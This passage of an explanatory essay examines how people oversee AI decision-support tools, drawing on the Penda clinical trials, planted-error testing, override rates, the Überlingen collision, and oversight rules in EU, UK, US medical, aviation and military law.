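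The researchers randomly gave half the officers access to the tool and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to about five or six fewer visits with such an error per 100.

At first, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. The rate fell to 20% only after Penda made the software faster, coached officers and showed them how they compared with their peers. Officers with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month and 13% fewer afterwards. They also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from the alerts.

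In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported no clear benefit in patient outcomes.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,347 patients |
| Encouragement to act on alerts | Coaching and comparison with peers | No additional incentives |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
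| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without |

The groups in the 2026 trial were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely. A small one is possible, and a trial of this size could easily miss it because so few treatments failed.

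The two results are compatible, because most patients in primary care recover whether or not the officer makes a mistake, and the records improved in the 2026 trial too. But a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can also reduce the errors reviewers find without changing the care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the 2025 study, and several of its employees co-authored it. The doctors who judged the records did not know which officers had used the tool, but they agreed with one another about errors only somewhat more often than would be expected by chance.

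In the 2025 study, doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Officers who stopped checking their work once they saw green would therefore miss many errors.

### Planting errors

An organisation needs many wrong recommendations to measure how often reviewers catch them. If a machine is wrong in 0.1% of cases, 100,000 cases produce about 100 real errors, and some of those may go undetected. Airport X-ray screening uses a quicker method, in which software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener has decided, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener spotted it.

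An organisation that plants errors in 1% of cases gets 100 tests in 10,000 cases. The ten reviewers, who together handle 1,000 recommendations a day, would complete those tests in ten days instead of 100 days. If they catch 80 of the 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted cases take about 48 minutes of the team's review time a day.

Measuring individual reviewers' performance takes longer. Each of the ten reviewers would see only about ten planted errors in that time, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average would have a 12% chance of catching six or fewer. Managers should therefore use the early results to judge the interface and the workload, not individual reviewers.

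Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. If ten errors are planted in every 1,000 cases that contain one real error, a reviewer encounters eleven errors instead of one. In a 2007 study of visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts with many targets and full feedback helped people find more of them in later periods when targets were rare.

The measured catch rate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the machine's real mistakes. If they are cruder, the test will overstate how well reviewers perform, and reviewers may learn to search for the wrong things. Good sources include the machine's own past errors, errors from an older version and correct recommendations with one important fact changed. A tester could, for example, delete a clinic from the planning tool's map and see whether the reviewer finds it elsewhere. Planted errors cannot represent kinds of error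 that nobody has seen yet.

The software must remove every planted error before anyone can act on it, whatever the reviewer decides, and then show the real recommendation. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Planting errors is unsuitable when a few seconds' delay could be fatal. The organisation can run the tests in drills instead, although people may be more alert when they know it is a drill.

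### Second reviewers and random audits

If one reviewer catches 70% of errors, two reviewers who miss errors independently would together catch 91%. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 60% of the errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 95% of those but only 32.5% of the hard ones. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 82%.

A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a case may add little. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first decision, and preferably use a different source of information. Two radiologists are less independent if both look at the same scan than if one looks at the scan and the other reads the patient's history.

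Double review also has to fit into the same working day. If the ten reviewers check everything twice, each check gets 2.4 minutes instead of 4.8, and both reviewers may do worse. If either reviewer can block a recommendation, more good recommendations will also be blocked. Double review therefore makes most sense for a small number of irreversible actions.

Random audits come after the decision and can take as long as necessary, but they rarely find errors that reviewers missed. If a machine is wrong in 0.1% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, about 2 in 10,000 cases end with an approved error, so an audit of 500 approvals has only about a 10% chance of including one. Auditors can learn more from how reviewers worked, such as whether they opened the source documents. They should also examine refusals, which are usually few enough to check in full. Unlike planted errors, an audit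 can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody expected.

### What override rates can show

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect but isn't enough by itself to tell good reviewing from bad, though managers often cite it as evidence that review is working. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. A team that rejects exactly those 100 has an override rate of 1%, and so does a team that rejects 10 of them and 90 correct ones.

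Combined with an estimate of the machine's error rate, though, it sets a limit:

catch rate ≤ override rate / machine's error rate

If a machine is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers reject 0.2% of its recommendations, they catch at most 20% of its errors, even if every rejection is right. A rejection rate close to zero is harmless only if the machine is almost never wrong, and then the reviewers contribute almost nothing.

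Expert ratings of the advice can reveal unjustified refusals in the same way. In the 2026 Penda trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers did not follow the advice in 232 cases. At most 82 of those cases could involve the other alerts, so officers refused sound advice at least 150 times. The panel judged 72% of the officers' responses unjustified, including some in which they had followed the advice only partly.

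Comparing reviewers is also useful if the software assigns cases at random. If one person rejects 0.1% of recommendations and another rejects 3%, at least one of them is probably getting many cases wrong, and an audit can show which. A sudden fall in the override rate late in a shift could indicate fatigue, and a rise after a software update could indicate a new fault.

The rejection rate is much less useful once managers make it a target. Reviewers who have to reject 2% of recommendations will do so whether or not that many are wrong. Pressure to accept advice can instead lead reviewers to follow bad recommendations. Penda's comparisons with peers, for instance, rewarded officers for resolving red alerts. This was probably sensible when most alerts were sound, but the panel rated about 4% of those in the later trial as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and officers concerned about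 their ranking have a reason to follow those too. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a better target, provided it is measured together with the share of good recommendations they reject.

### When a person should follow the machine

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried collision-avoidance systems, which exchange signals to give the two crews compatible instructions. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the systems told the passenger jet's pilots to climb and the cargo plane's pilots to descend.

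The passenger plane's crew followed the controller, while the cargo plane's crew followed the system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators found that the international and national rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided the year before, when one crew followed a controller and the other followed the system.

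In 2003, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, clarified that pilots must follow the system's instruction immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. Warnings of a stall or of nearby ground still take priority.

Pilots have good reasons to follow the machine here. It measures the other aircraft's position directly and more often than the controller's radar does, and it has to predict only about the next half-minute of flight. A needless climb usually does little harm. Pilots have about five seconds to respond, which is too little time to weigh one source against another, and at night they may not be able to judge the other aircraft's path by eye.

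The system also depends on both crews cooperating. If each crew independently followed its instructions 90% of the time, both would do so in only 81% of encounters, and exactly one would in 18%. One crew's failure to respond is often survivable, because the other aircraft still moves away. The worst case is when a crew manoeuvres against its instruction and cancels out the other's escape, as happened at Überlingen. A pilot who acts on their own judgement can make the other crew's correct response dangerous.

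People still exercise judgement under this rule, but they do so beforehand, when they test the system, decide which warnings take priority and train crews to respond. Afterwards, investigators can examine whether the instruction was right.

A shortage of time does not by itself justify the same rule elsewhere. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border misidentified a returning British jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The pilots at Überlingen were similarly rushed, but if they had followed a false alarm, they would have made a needless climb rather than destroyed an aircraft.

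## What laws and regulators require

An organisation that deploys decision support usually has to show that a competent person oversees the system, and the supplier has to state how accurate it is. The main rules written for AI and automated decisions don't set a minimum accuracy or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### Oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks emergency calls, triages emergency patients or helps keep a power grid safe, as well as many AI medical devices. The Act does not cover systems made exclusively for military use.

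The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
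- stop the system safely.

These duties fall on the supplier. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Legislation rarely mentions automation bias by name. A requirement that reviewers be aware of it is modest, because a training course could make every reviewer aware of it without helping any of them catch more errors.

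The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because a second checker who simply trusts the first adds nothing. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, border control, migration and asylum, so the rule may not cover some of the main users.

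Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy that stays consistent throughout the system's life. Suppliers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also guard against feedback loops, such as a sepsis tool learning from patients whose sepsis its alarms helped prevent.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, turns some of these requirements into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the supplier has documented the system's error rates and limits. A supplier could answer yes and still sell a poor tool, so someone has to judge what accuracy is appropriate and which measures to use. A buyer of the chest X-ray tool tested in India, for example, would need to know how many abnormal X-rays it missed as well as how often its "normal" calls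 were right.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An ambulance service that uses AI to rank calls therefore has about eight months less to prepare than a hospital that uses an AI scanner. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the dates were moved because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

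### When a person's role is too thin to count

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, generally prohibits decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented.

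In *Case C‑634/21* (SCHUFA, 2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a supplier could avoid this rule by leaving the last step to someone else. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would generally be unable to.

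Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depended on the finding about how banks behaved. The court did not set a percentage above which advice becomes a decision, and the case concerned credit, not medicine or emergency dispatch. Still, a supplier whose recommendations people almost always follow cannot assume that having a person at the end of the process takes the system outside Article 22.

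This creates a problem for near-certain systems. If a tool is right in 9,990 of 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer follows it in 9,990 of them and a reviewer who never checks follows it in all 10,000. A court that considered only how often people follow the advice could hardly tell the two reviewers apart. An organisation could offer better evidence by showing how its reviewers respond to planted errors, although the judgment does not establish whether that would be enough.

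The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make many significant decisions this way, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

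Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, including health data. A solely automated decision that uses such data needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or a contract. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. If staff have no meaningful involvement, this is automated decision-making, so the hospital has a strong reason to involve them meaningfully.

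The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify what counts. It requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) advises that review must be more than token, and should be timely and competent. The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May.

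Organisations seem to find the test difficult. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

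The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who has four seconds to press an "approve" button has such an opportunity, but that involvement would be hard to call meaningful.

### Advice a clinician can check

In the United States, a law of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

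1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that finds suspicious patches on a scan is therefore a device, even if a radiologist can easily check its findings. For other software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has changed how it applies the last two criteria. The table compares its 2022 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *Clinical Decision Support Software*, with the current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Neither version is legally binding.

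| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the judgement criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Time-critical advice | Fails both the judgement and the review criteria | Fails the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check |
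| Risk scores | Fail the judgement criterion | The FDA tolerates some, such as long-term heart risk, but not the risk of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours |
| Explaining the advice | A summary of the logic or methods, the data and the test results | A summary of the general approach, the data and the test results, in suitable detail and without overloading the reader |

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that people are more likely to accept software's output uncritically when it gives a single answer than when it gives a list. The 2026 version drops that warning but keeps the one that urgency increases automation bias.

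Research has not established whether it is better for software to show a single diagnosis or a list. Radiologists who saw a single wrong suggestion usually followed it, but that experiment did not test whether a list would have helped. Requiring software to add implausible diagnoses to a list would also be of little use. One of the FDA's examples allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". That condition suits near-certain systems, but the guidance does not specify a probability.

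Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. The exemption for single recommendations is also less secure than the one in the statute. DLA Piper (2026) warns that the FDA can withdraw it for a particular product or a whole category.

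*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. If a doctor has no time to check urgent advice, a regulator has good reason to examine the software instead. For slower decisions, however, the exemption depends on whether professionals can review the advice, not on whether they do or catch its errors. The FDA suggests that developers may need to test this with users only "in some cases".

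### Levels of assistance in aviation

The AI Act leaves most of aviation to the industry's regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority the pilot, controller or other user keeps. The second issue of its machine-learning guidance, from March 2024, has six levels.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
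| 1B | Helps to choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Decision support belongs at EASA's level 1. A tool that predicts where two flight paths will cross would be 1A, and one that also proposes a new route would be 1B. EASA's detailed guidance covers levels 1 and 2, and the agency expects more evidence for higher levels of AI and for systems whose failures would be more dangerous. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards making these expectations part of aviation rules.

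The levels show who has authority but not whether that person has time to use it. The collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen does not use machine learning, but it resembles a 1B function when it proposes a climb to a pilot, who must normally obey within seconds. To judge whether the user is a real safeguard, a regulator therefore needs to know how long the user has to respond, as well as the system's level.

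### Military decision support

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls those operators can understand. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, before development and again before use.

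A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected generally does not need that approval, even if software found and ranked the targets, though the design and testing rules still apply. A separate planning tool such as Maven is not a weapon and seems to fall outside the directive, even though an error in the tool can lead to the same strike as an error in the weapon. The review that the White House ordered in 2026 could address this gap.

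The law of war applies whatever tool an officer uses. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An officer who relied on a model's confidence figure would have a weak defence if other evidence was readily available, as the public images of the school in Minab were.

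The ICRC wants armed forces to use AI to support, not replace, the judgements the law requires people to make. It recommends that users be able to check a tool's output against other information and that commanders be ready to slow decisions down. These recommendations are not legally binding, and the new treaty the ICRC has called for would limit autonomous weapons, not software that advises a commander.

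Governments made little progress on binding rules at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility and supported risk assessments, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse it.

### Ben Green's case against oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the false assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. If people cannot, requiring oversight may do more harm than good. Officials can justify buying a flawed tool by saying that a person will correct its mistakes. When the tool causes harm, blame falls on the reviewer instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

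Green would require a government agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

In the mammogram and lung pathology studies, readers caught only about a quarter of the machine's errors, which supports much of Green's first claim. But changing the conditions can change what people do, so these results don't show that oversight must fail everywhere. Officers at the Kenyan clinics left far fewer serious alerts unresolved after they got coaching and faster software.

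Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if the person has the power to intervene, understands the situation, has enough self-control and intends to do the job properly. Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that plan for this, for example by having several people decide together and limiting their terms.

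Defenders of the AI Act can also cite Article 14, which describes human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. On paper, then, a supplier cannot use a reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system. Removing the reviewer could also leave a wronged patient or loan applicant with nobody who can reverse the decision.

Green's objection is strongest where a human role exempts a system from other duties. In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved. In the United States, software that gives advice a clinician can review may not be regulated as a medical device at all. In these cases, regulators should ask for evidence that the review works before they relax the other rules. The objection is weaker under the AI Act, which requires human oversight as well as accuracy,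 though a buyer may still trust a tool too much because someone is overseeing it.

### Which duties numbers can test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Numerical measures can still show whether parts of many duties have been met.

| Duty | What an organisation can measure | What someone has to judge |
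|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy (EU) | Error rates on new, representative cases | Which errors matter, and how many are acceptable |
| Consistent performance (EU) | Changes in error rates over time and after updates | How large a change is acceptable |
| Awareness of automation bias (EU) | Reviewers' knowledge, and their catch rate | Whether they know enough |
| Power to override or stop the system (EU) | How often and how quickly it works in drills | Whether staff feel free to use it |
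| Two separate confirmations (EU) | Records of who checked what, and when | Whether the checks were truly independent |
| Meaningful involvement (UK) | Review time, catch rate and good advice rejected | How much influence is enough |
| Ability to review the basis of advice (US medicine) | Whether users find planted flaws in the time available | Whether the explanation suits the profession |
| Appropriate human judgement (US weapons) | Time and information available to the operator | What "appropriate" means for a particular use of force |

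Measuring a reviewer's catch rate can take far fewer cases than the 2,995 or more needed to show that a machine is 99.9% accurate. Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that a hospital's review team catches more than 80% of errors. The hospital could plant 100 realistic errors and require the team to catch at least 87. A team that truly catches 80% of errors would pass about 5% of the time, and one that catches 90% would pass about 88% of the time.

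The hospital would also have to measure how much good advice the team rejects, and the regulator would still have to choose the 80% figure, which none of these laws or guidelines sets. That choice depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm a missed error does.
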